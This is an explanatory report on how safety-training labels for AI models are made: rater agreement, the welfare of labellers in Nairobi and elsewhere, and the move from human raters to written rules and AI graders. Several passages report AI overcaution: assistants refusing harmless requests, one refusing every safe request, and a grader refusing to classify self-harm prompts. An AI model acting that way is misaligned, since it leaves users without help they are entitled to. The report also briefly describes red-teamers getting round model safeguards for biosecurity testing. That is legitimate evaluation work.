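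Agreement can be higher still when the subject is narrow. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers judged 150 chatbot answers about recurrent mouth ulcers and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.855 on whether each was safe.

Annotators may not need subject expertise to reach high agreement. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three people with experience of AI safety work labelled responses using a detailed specification of what each category prohibits, and all three agreed on 97.88% of responses before any discussion. They had to decide whether a response gave "actionable support" for prohibited behaviour. This is easy to judge for a threatening letter but hard for a chemical procedure, where three careful people without a chemistry background could agree on the wrong label.

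OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports agreement figures from a much larger clinical exercise. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, but some wrote model answers or advised on policy, and the company doesn't say how many rated responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

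OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figures don't correct for chance. They would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if four in five were desirable. The raw percentages are also lower than the 82% agreement BeaverTails crowdworkers reached on whether an answer was safe. This shows that a panel of specialists doesn't necessarily agree more often than crowdworkers, but not that clinicians are less reliable, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

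### Where developers use specialists

There are too few specialists to label everything. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed about 1,800 responses, while a preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of comparisons. Developers therefore tend to use experts where a few judgments can influence many labels.

Specialists can contribute their expertise by helping to write the policy that others apply. OpenAI consulted specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism on which biological threats to plan for and what its usage rules should say. For research that could be used for good or harm, its policy is to give general explanations and withhold details that would let a novice cause harm. Only someone who knows the field can say which details those are, but once an expert has specified them, others can apply the policy more easily. For mental health, OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics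 for judging long conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes clinical expertise as concentrated in its rubric, and uses a language model to score individual conversations.

Experts also build gold-standard datasets. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check OpenAI's evaluation data. Bentley and colleagues tested AI graders against the majority rating of three clinicians, and OpenAI similarly checks graders against physicians in HealthBench, its medical benchmark. A majority of three hides the kind of disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found, so Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting reliability for each quality separately and asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for the assistant to act more cautiously or for a person to review the case.

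One person rarely has all the skills needed to test a model for specialised hazards. OpenAI notes that most biologists have little experience of getting round a model's safeguards, so it pairs them with red-teamers for its most sophisticated tests. The red-teamer gets the model to answer, and the biologist can judge whether the answer matters.

Expertise helps most with catching factual mistakes, such as those about whether a procedure would work or whether a reply omits a question that clinicians consider essential. In biology, experiments can also check the experts' judgments. OpenAI is investing in laboratory studies of whether novices with AI help succeed at harmless stand-in tasks. Mental health has no comparable test, because the effect of a reply may take months to appear and depends on a user whom the rater never meets. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study said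 the profession predicts suicide risk with only 54% accuracy.

Expertise does not determine how directive an assistant should be with someone in crisis, or whether it must always say that it is not a professional. Raters A and C could easily agree on whether a response includes that disclaimer and still disagree on whether it should.

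## What does the work do to the people who read harmful text?

People who judge harm have to read harmful text, sometimes for hours a day. Anthropic surveyed some of its reviewers in 2022 and found little distress. Workers in Nairobi who labelled text for OpenAI around the same time described lasting psychological harm. Both accounts may be accurate, because the two jobs differed greatly in pay, material and how easily a worker could refuse to read something.

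### Anthropic's reviewers

Ganguli and colleagues considered reviewing attack transcripts riskier than carrying out the attacks. Unlike red-teamers, reviewers don't choose the subject of the attacks they read. The researchers interviewed people who had managed this risk at large technology companies and adopted much of their advice.

Reviewers saw a preview of the harmful text and could skip the transcript. They earned at least $20 an hour, regardless of how many transcripts they finished. They also shared a Slack channel with the researchers. The instructions warned them what to expect and suggested taking breaks, limiting their hours and alternating with milder tasks.

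In an optional survey, at first sent after every 100 conversations, reviewers rated how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, and some reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the tasks.

These averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. An average of 0.31 means the responses total about 15 points. That total could come from fifteen responses of 1, or from three responses of 4 and one of 3, with the rest zeros in either case. The same average could therefore reflect mild unease among many reviewers or severe distress in a few.

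The survey also gives little evidence about other workplaces. Anthropic limited the reviewing to a small group of Upwork freelancers because it had a closer relationship with them. Anyone who found the first few transcripts unbearable could leave before the survey arrived. The researchers sent it by hand through the same Slack channel they used to give instructions, and replies came in sporadically. The survey asked only about the tasks just completed, so it would miss symptoms that appeared months later.

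This survey also did not cover the people who produced the harmlessness comparisons. Most of them worked through Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid by the task, although its advisers had recommended paying for time. The 50 or so most active red-teamers each held roughly 620 hostile conversations. Ganguli and colleagues report that red-teamers enjoyed their task too, but the ratings they publish are for the reviewing task.

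### Labelling text for OpenAI in Nairobi

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, reports that in November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, some in graphic detail. Their labels were used to train a detector of toxic text that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT, and were not harmlessness comparisons.

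Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who remained anonymous for fear of losing their livelihoods. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic scene of bestiality. The companies disputed several parts of the account.

| | Workers and documents | Companies' reply |
|---|---|---|
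| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly refused individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |
| Why Sama ended the work eight months early | Managers cited a TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories |

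The dispute over workload matters for accuracy as well as strain. A worker who reads 150 to 250 passages a shift has two to four minutes for each, while one who reads 70 has nearly eight. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had left pay and mental health support to Sama. It had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. By this account, the workers had some of the same protections as Anthropic's reviewers, but those Perrigo interviewed described heavy pressure to be productive. Accounts from four of about 36 workers can't establish how common the harm was, but they show that written descriptions alone can continue to disturb people after they read them.

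### Diagnoses and lawsuits

Medical evidence exists for a different group, the people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* reported in 2023 that nearly 200 of these moderators were suing Facebook and Sama over their working conditions. One, Nathan Nkunzimana, recalled looking at horrors for eight hours a day while some colleagues screamed or cried.

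Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that lawyers filed the medical reports in December 2024. BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records, quotes an affidavit in which Kanyanya found many moderators still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

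A clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence of harm than a mood survey, but these diagnoses were presented to support one side of a legal case, and they don't establish how much of the illness the material caused. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to examine similar people who had done other work for similar pay. The claimants had left their jobs and were in a long legal dispute, which can itself cause distress.

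At least 70% of the claimants were diagnosed, but that isn't a rate for moderators in general, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. However, Perrigo reported that about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating content for Facebook. If these were largely the same people as the claimants, the lawsuit includes most of the final workforce, and this selection bias is less of a problem.

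Other claims remain allegations. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit in which a worker accuses Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, of abuse and intimidation. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* draws on affidavits and internal emails from 30 former workers' allegations. Facebook has said it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support. It settled with American moderators in 2020, but the settlement isn't a court finding about what caused their illness.

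The dispute continued in 2026, although Sama had by then stopped moderating for Meta and turned to work such as labelling AI data. In April, Sama announced more than 1,000 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract (AP, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was closing. With Sama closing, it matters more whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

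Data workers have also begun documenting their own conditions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in six countries, including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, did research with their colleagues. One contribution, Mathenge's documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, covers the problems at Sama that led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyans who still do underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Such testimony can reveal problems that a company's own survey misses, but it doesn't measure how many workers have them.

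Moderating Facebook is probably more harmful than rating an assistant's responses. Moderators see images and videos of real victims and spend whole shifts on whatever users have reported. Harmlessness raters mostly read text that a model wrote, and Anthropic's red-teamers could avoid any subject they found upsetting. The rate of illness among the Nairobi moderators is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among raters. The Sama text labellers' work falls between the two, since they read text but did so full-time and on the worst subjects.

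### Does exposure change the labels?

A developer could measure whether reading harmful text changes how raters label by giving them the same gold-set items at the start and end of a project. Neither Anthropic's survey nor the reporting on Sama includes such a comparison, so the effects below are mostly inferences.

The closest measurement comes from PluriHarms, where people who had encountered a lot of abuse online gave higher harm scores. This is some evidence against the idea that exposure makes people more tolerant. But the study compared different people rather than the same people before and after exposure, and someone who has suffered abuse online may react differently from someone who reads it for a living.

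Tired raters presumably make more random mistakes. They may also become more lenient, since the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores. If fatigue makes raters inconsistent in the same way, they will label some dangerous responses as safe late in a shift.

Growing tolerance would affect safety labels and comparisons differently. Suppose a rater mentally scores harm from 0 to 100 and marks anything above 50 as unsafe. If months of reading graphic text raise that threshold to 60, the rater will now mark every response scored between 50 and 60 as safe. Other raters with the same history would probably share this bias.

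Comparisons are less vulnerable, because a rater who finds everything ten points milder will still pick the same response as the worse one. They become less reliable when bad responses begin to look alike. If a rater perceives only half of a two-point gap, the chance of correctly identifying the worse response falls from 88% to 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Skipping protects the reviewer but can leave the worst material without labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are severe, each transcript needs three ratings, and reviewers skip 30% of the severe ones they see and 2% of the rest. If nobody else supplies the skipped ratings, about 34 severe transcripts and 847 others will have all three. Severe transcripts would then make up about 4% of the fully rated set, compared with 10% of the original.

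The developer can pass skipped transcripts to other reviewers, but then the people least disturbed by the material label most of it. They may judge it more leniently, or they may be better at reading it calmly. Ganguli and colleagues describe the preview but don't report how often reviewers skipped transcripts, so the size of either effect in their data is unknown.

Letting red-teamers choose their subjects can also leave gaps in the comparisons. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech and violence. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were less common. Some red-teamers may have avoided these subjects, as the instructions encouraged them to, and others may not have thought of them. In either case, the reward model has fewer examples of some of the gravest harms to learn from.

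The way workers are paid can damage the data even when the material doesn't upset anyone. Some red-teamers reused a template asking for insulting terms beginning with a particular letter, changing only the target and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to Mechanical Turk's incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. Sama's labellers could earn commission for speed as well as accuracy. Hourly pay protects workers and removes the direct reward for rushing, so it may also improve the labels.

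### How much reading can AI graders remove?

An AI grader can take over most of the routine reading of harmful text. One rule-based system used a gold set of 518 items, about one for every 80 comparisons in Anthropic's base harmlessness data. Automation spares people less of this reading if they first have to label examples to train the grader. Sama's workers, for example, read graphic passages to train OpenAI's toxicity detector to recognise them.

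Some people still have to read harmful text. Rule writers need real examples to decide what a policy should allow, and gold-set labellers need difficult ones to test whether the grader follows the policy. A language model can write attacks in place of a red-teamer, but somebody has to check whether they worked. Auditors also read a great deal of harmful text. To audit Anthropic's dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues read about 1,800 responses that they judged harmful.

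Automation can also concentrate exposure, because AI graders handle the easy cases and pass the alarming ones to people. Suppose 20 people split 10,000 responses, of which 500 are severe, so each person reads 25 severe responses. An AI grader then takes over 9,500 responses and sends people the other 500, half of which are severe. People read half as much severe material in total. But if the developer keeps only one reader, that person reads 250 severe responses, ten times as many as each person read before. The developer could avoid this by spreading the remaining work across more people and mixing in milder items.

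Labellers also lose income when this work ends. One worker told Perrigo that when Sama's managers said they no longer wanted to expose employees to dangerous material, the labellers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Junior labellers had earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content. Most of the team moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

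## Did unreliable labels cause the move to written rules?

Unreliable labels contributed to the move to written rules, mainly because they consistently rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the papers that introduced written rules and AI graders, developers hardly mentioned disagreement between raters. They complained at least as much about delay and cost as about bad labels, and those problems would have remained even with perfect raters.

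People also tend to treat two separate changes as one. Developers wrote down a standard of harm, and they had a language model apply it. Either change is possible without the other, and between 2022 and 2024 developers tried all four combinations.

### People or models, with and without rules

Anthropic's crowdworkers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. When DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions, it wrote 23 detailed rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

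Three months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model instead of human raters to choose the less harmful of two responses. The model applied one of 16 principles, drawn at random, but the standard remained loose. One principle favoured whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", which still leaves most of the judgment to the grader.

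OpenAI combined an AI grader with detailed rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a model check each response for specific features, such as whether a refusal contained a short apology or criticised the user. For comparison, they trained another assistant on labels from people who followed similarly detailed guidelines. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* introduced another method, which teaches the assistant the text of the safety policy and grades its answers using a reward model with access to the same policy.

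| | Little or no written standard | Detailed written rules |
|---|---|---|
| **People grade** | Anthropic's crowdworkers (April 2022) | Sparrow (September 2022), OpenAI's human baseline (2024) |
| **A model grades** | Constitutional AI (December 2022) | Rule-based rewards (2024), deliberative alignment (December 2024) |

The dates don't show that rules replaced labels after labels failed. Glaese and colleagues note that Google had already used human labels for individual rules with its earlier chatbot LaMDA, and Anthropic's researchers knew of that work when they published their own dataset. Methods were also in use before papers about them appeared. OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, so Mu and colleagues were explaining a decision that was more than a year old.

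### Rules for human raters

DeepMind wrote rules in large part because of concerns about reliability. Glaese and colleagues argued that human supervision works only if raters are well informed and motivated and the procedure can withstand their mistakes. They also considered broad terms such as "toxicity" too ambiguous, and based their rules on narrower definitions.

They then tested whether specific rules made raters agree more. Raters held 1,078 conversations with a chatbot. In about half, they tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest, a general rule against harmful statements. Two raters then judged each conversation on each rule. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for the general rule. It was 0.53 when the researchers merged the answers on the specific rules into a single judgment of whether the chatbot had broken any of them. The 95% confidence intervals (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47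 to 0.59) don't overlap.

Both figures come from the same conversations, so easier material can't explain the gain. Some of the gain could still be an artefact, because alpha depends on how common each label is, and the merged verdict may have flagged more conversations than the general rule did. An alpha of 0.53 is also far from reliable.

Specific rules missed some harms as well. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters attacked the general rule, they found a harm that no specific rule covered. But raters seldom thought of asking for financial advice unless that was their assigned rule, even though the general task's instructions listed it as an example.

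### Why evasive answers scored well

Anthropic's main complaint about its human labels concerned evasive answers. Bai and colleagues' April 2022 paper described early models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, these models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

The labels rewarded evasive replies. If one response is "I can't answer that" and the other discusses the request and explains why acting on it would hurt someone, a worker looking for the more harmful response will tend to pick the second, because the first contains nothing to object to. The reward model then learns to score evasive replies higher. To get that higher score, the assistant only has to recognise a hostile prompt, which is much easier than learning to answer well. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues added that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of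 a conversation after one objectionable question.

Anthropic had wanted something closer to a "hostage negotiator", the researchers' term for a model that explains the harm and perhaps talks the user out of the plan. The model could learn little of this from the labels, because workers steered each conversation towards the worse response.

The labels were systematically biased relative to that aim. Adding raters wouldn't have removed the bias, and more reliable raters would have made it stronger, because random mistakes shrink the gap between the two rewards.

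This is harder to call an error by the raters. Anthropic asked them which response was more harmful, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe evasive responses as completely harmless. The raters seem to have answered correctly, but the question was the wrong one for training the assistant Anthropic wanted.

Some of the problem came from training rather than from the labels. Training had pushed the assistant's harmlessness score to the top of the range found in the data while its helpfulness still had room to improve. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this without relabelling, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

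### Anthropic's stated motives

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave four motives for Constitutional AI. They wanted to end the assistant's evasiveness and to use AI to help supervise other AI, including systems that might come to outperform people. They also wanted to make the principles behind the assistant's behaviour visible, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise what the assistant learns from them. Finally, they wanted to change the training objective without waiting for new labels.

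Rater disagreement isn't on the list, although Anthropic had reported the 63% agreement figure only eight months earlier. The researchers came closest to mentioning it when they said they wanted less human supervision, but of higher quality. They did mention workers' personal biases, but in a caveat about a separate test that scored harm from 0 to 4.

Researchers write such lists to introduce a method, and may leave out some of their reasons. Anthropic's handling of its other labels is better evidence. It kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, though there is little reason to think that crowdworkers agreed more about helpfulness than about harm. In BeaverTails, the agreement rates for the two were within two percentage points. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they could have mixed human and AI labels for harm, and that they left the human ones out to show that the technique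 worked.

Anthropic also collected more than 18,000 crowdworker comparisons of the finished models' helpfulness and harmlessness. It would probably not have used crowdworkers for the final evaluation if it had concluded that their judgments were too noisy to use. An evaluation can tolerate random mistakes because it averages over thousands of choices, but the same is largely true of training a reward model.

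The change depended partly on language models having become good enough to label responses. Before replacing any human labels, the researchers tested models on 438 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and they expected larger ones to compete with reward models trained on human choices.

### OpenAI's complaints about human labels

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to blaming the raters. They wrote that human safety data takes a lot of time and money to collect and maintain, and goes out of date when the policy or users' behaviour changes. They added that raters who receive vague instructions may fall back on personal biases, and gave the example of raters who favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number regardless of where the user was.

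More raters with the same habit would have repeated the mistake. A line in the guidelines might have prevented it, such as one telling raters not to reward a hotline number unless the user is known to be in the country it serves. An AI grader could need the same line, since vague instructions are a problem for AI graders too. Mu and colleagues criticised Constitutional AI for this vagueness, because a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what harm is.

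In its public announcement, OpenAI gave only practical reasons and did not mention the raters' biases. It said that human feedback was inefficient for routine, repetitive tasks and that a change of policy could make existing labels useless.

The delay caused by relabelling may have mattered more than the payments to raters. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, with about 20 comparisons per task, relabelling its 42,000 base harmlessness comparisons would have cost roughly $16,000 to $20,000. Experienced annotators like OpenAI's presumably cost more, and they also need training and auditing. Even so, a company that spends heavily on computing could pay for occasional relabelling more easily than it could delay a model each time the policy changed.

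By December 2024, OpenAI was objecting even to correct labels. In the paper on deliberative alignment, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argued that a model trained on labelled examples has to infer the policy behind them, which uses data inefficiently and leaves the model poorly prepared for unfamiliar cases. Neither perfect agreement among raters nor an AI grader that only produced labels would solve these problems.

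Guan and colleagues also argued that fewer people are qualified to label as models improve, and proposed reserving human expertise for evaluation. This is the only stated reason that concerns raters' ability to judge. It is persuasive for specialised hazards but less so for everyday refusals, where the rater often only needs to notice that the assistant turned down a harmless request.

### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

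In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first planned to change the crowdworkers' task to choosing the best response to a hostile prompt, with clearer instructions to avoid the confusion they had seen in early trials. By December, the company had published a method that used AI labels instead.

The December paper contains some evidence that the original plan could have worked. For the final comparisons, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the assistant trained on the old harmlessness labels had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, which the researchers attributed to growing evasiveness. So a small change in the instruction apparently led crowdworkers to penalise evasiveness, which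 they had previously rewarded. Anthropic had also switched to workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers used the new instruction only for these tests. The human labels they trained on came from the earlier period, so the paper compares AI labels with labels from people who were asked a different question. A fair test would have used an assistant trained on human labels collected under the new instruction, which the paper doesn't include.

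OpenAI's human baseline is less encouraging. Its annotators had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, they gave a perfect refusal 7 points and any response with disallowed content 1 point. Yet the first assistant that Mu and colleagues trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation.

The assistant refused everything because of the mix of responses in its training data, not because individual labels were wrong. Annotators generated four responses to each prompt before scoring them, and the instructions asked for a diverse set without specifying how often it should include a refusal. Only about a third of the sets for safe requests contained a refusal marked as bad. There were about 2,700 safe prompts and as many unsafe ones, so refusing was the right answer about 2,700 times and a wrong one only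 about 900 times. The reward model therefore learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50. The next assistant no longer refused everything, but it was still overcautious.

A better instruction would have prevented this too, if anybody had foreseen the gap. Mu and colleagues discovered it only after a full round of training. They also had to correct their AI grader several times, comparing its answers with a gold set and rewording its instructions. But a corrected instruction to a model applies immediately to every response, whereas a developer who corrects human raters may have to discard the old labels and collect new ones.

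Anthropic's AI labels needed similar repairs. When the researchers trained the assistant for too long, it became harsh with users or added stock assurances that they were valued and cared for. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Clearer instructions could therefore probably have fixed the evasive answers and the hotline numbers, but each correction would have taken longer with people. Rater disagreement may also have contributed indirectly, by leading researchers to write guidelines that a model could follow in the raters' place. Mu and colleagues point out that researchers already had to write guidelines specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgment, and that such guidelines are ideal for instructing a model.

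### Was it to protect the raters?

These papers present sparing people from harmful text as a side benefit. Glaese and colleagues let raters skip tasks without penalty, limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics and surveyed raters' well-being. They also noted that models trained on specific rules need fewer labels, which helps when collecting labels could hurt people. A rule-specific model trained on half the data ranked a rule-breaking conversation above an acceptable one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety model trained on all of it.

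Bai, Kadavath and colleagues mentioned near the end of their paper that developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for such unsavoury work. Neither Mu and colleagues nor OpenAI's announcement listed rater welfare among the reasons. Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI early in 2022, and TIME reported the labellers' distress in January 2023, so OpenAI knew about the risk by then. Any link between that experience and its use of AI graders is speculation.

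The table sorts the possible causes by whether developers stated them, only implied them, or gave no support for them in these papers.

| Possible cause | For writing detailed rules or principles | For replacing raters with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and cost | Unsupported | Stated by Anthropic (delay) and OpenAI (both) |
| Labels that rewarded evasion | Implied by Anthropic's new instruction to crowdworkers | Stated by Anthropic |
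| Vague instructions and personal bias | Stated by DeepMind and OpenAI | Stated by OpenAI |
| Random disagreement between raters | Implied by DeepMind's agreement test | Unsupported |
| Too few qualified raters | Unsupported | Stated by OpenAI in December 2024 |
| Making the principles visible | Stated by Anthropic | Unsupported |
| Rater welfare | Side benefit for DeepMind | Side benefit for Anthropic |

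### Who labels safety data now

People still label safety data, but at OpenAI much of the documented work has shifted to researchers and specialists. For rule-based rewards, the researchers themselves labelled the 518 responses in the gold set and sorted another 1,338 prompts for evaluation. The company's work with clinicians and biologists in 2025 is another example of this shift.

Training data relies less on human judgments of harm. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, calls deliberative alignment a prominent technique and notes that it needs no human-written reasoning. OpenAI also generates the example answers automatically. Human preferences still matter for qualities that are hard to put into rules. OpenAI recommended combining rules with human feedback. For an essay, for example, rules could enforce a ban on slang, and human feedback could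 be used to judge coherence. It is unclear how much safety data ordinary raters still produce.

Both companies saw risks in relying less on people. OpenAI said a biased grader could amplify its own biases with less human oversight to catch them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had warned in 2022 that developers could more easily release a system that people had not thoroughly tested or observed.

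## How does grading by written rules work, and how did it compare with human labels?

In OpenAI's comparison, an assistant trained with written rules answered 97% of safe requests, while one trained on human labels answered 85%. But the assistant trained on human labels never gave an unsafe answer in that test, and the rule-trained one sometimes did. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged assistants trained with written principles more harmless than one trained on human labels. Neither result shows that a model applying rules judges harm better than a person does, because the human labels in both experiments were at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to people's judgment.

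### Constitutional AI, step by step

Constitutional AI starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave it hostile prompts, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complied. They then had it criticise its answer using one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a new principle each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often wrong or exaggerated, but the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm.

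The fine-tuned model next writes two responses to each hostile prompt, and an AI grader compares them in place of a crowdworker. The grader receives a few worked examples, the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two responses, marked A and B. The label is the grader's probabilities for the two letters, rescaled to sum to 100%. If the grader gives A a probability of 0.42 and B 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, the label is 70% for A and 30% for B.

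The grader's label is a probability that records its uncertainty, whereas training treats a crowdworker's choice as certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% label fits best with a reward gap of 0.85 points, so an uncertain label can't push the two responses' rewards very far apart. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that these labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When they let the grader reason step by step before answering, it nearly always put almost all the probability on one response. They got the best results by restricting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the reward gap at about 0.4 points. Without that restriction, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

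The grader labelled one pair for each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of which a language model had written. The researchers mixed these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used its scores in reinforcement learning, just as they had with human labels.

### Anthropic's tests

The researchers first tested whether a language model could pick the better of two responses. They had already written and ranked 221 pairs of responses, but models now chose the intended response well over 90% of the time. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms, including some in which the worse response was evasive.

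The researchers compared language models of several sizes with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices, using all 438 pairs. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models considerably, and averaging five attempts helped a little more. The largest model came close to the human-trained reward models. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers counted evasion as a fault, while the reward models had learned from crowdworkers who favored it. Those models would tend to lose points on pairs involving evasion even if they had learned their raters' choices perfectly.

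For the main evaluation, crowdworkers talked with two assistants at once and chose between their responses at every turn. Anthropic collected 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, covering 24 versions of its assistants. It converted the choices into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means that people prefer that assistant's response about 64% of the time. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI labels were more harmless than the one trained on human labels. Letting the grader reason before judging made the resulting assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

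The evaluators had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the evaluation penalised the human-label assistant for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. Another of Anthropic's measures was less affected by this problem. The researchers trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful an attacker would consider an attack, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 hostile prompts. By that measure, the human-label assistant also became steadily less harmful during training.

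The assistants differed in their starting models as well as their labels. Those trained on AI labels began reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-label assistant began from a model without that fine-tuning. The AI labels also outnumbered the roughly 44,000 human harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's earlier dataset by about four to one.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, pointed out that Anthropic had not directly compared human and AI labels, and ran such a test at Google. They trained one reward model on the original human labels in Anthropic's dataset and another on labels that PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the same data. Graders sometimes favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then judged responses from the assistants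 trained with these reward models, one response at a time, and rated 88% of the AI-label assistant's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label assistant and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning.

An evasive reply would count as harmless in this test, so the AI labels' lead doesn't depend on penalising evasion, and the test doesn't show whether the assistant refused too much. Lee and colleagues chose the grader's instructions by how well its choices matched human ones, yet training on its labels produced a more harmless assistant than training on human labels. This would make sense if the grader applied the raters' general standard without their random mistakes.

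The method needs a capable grader. *RLCD* (2023) tested AI harmlessness labels with models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the resulting reward models agreed with people less often than chance. The larger version still made the assistant less harmful, but the smaller one had little effect.

### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's rule-based rewards leave less to the grader's judgment than Constitutional AI's principles do. The method starts from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which specifies how to respond to each. Mu and colleagues used a simplified version that covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

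Under that policy, the assistant should agree to write a story whose main character dies by suicide. It should answer a request for malware with a "hard refusal", which contains only a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. A user who talks of wanting to die should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of suicide.

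Mu and colleagues turned these requirements into 21 propositions that are each true or false of a given response, such as that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user or that it contains disallowed content. The grader answers yes or no to one proposition at a time, and its probability of answering "yes" is used to calculate the reward. Mu and colleagues had observed that models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against a long policy.

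They used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it identified disallowed content more precisely. A model with safety training may refuse to grade. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to classify 200 prompts by topic and other features. It responded to eight of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm with a refusal or a message of support instead of a classification.

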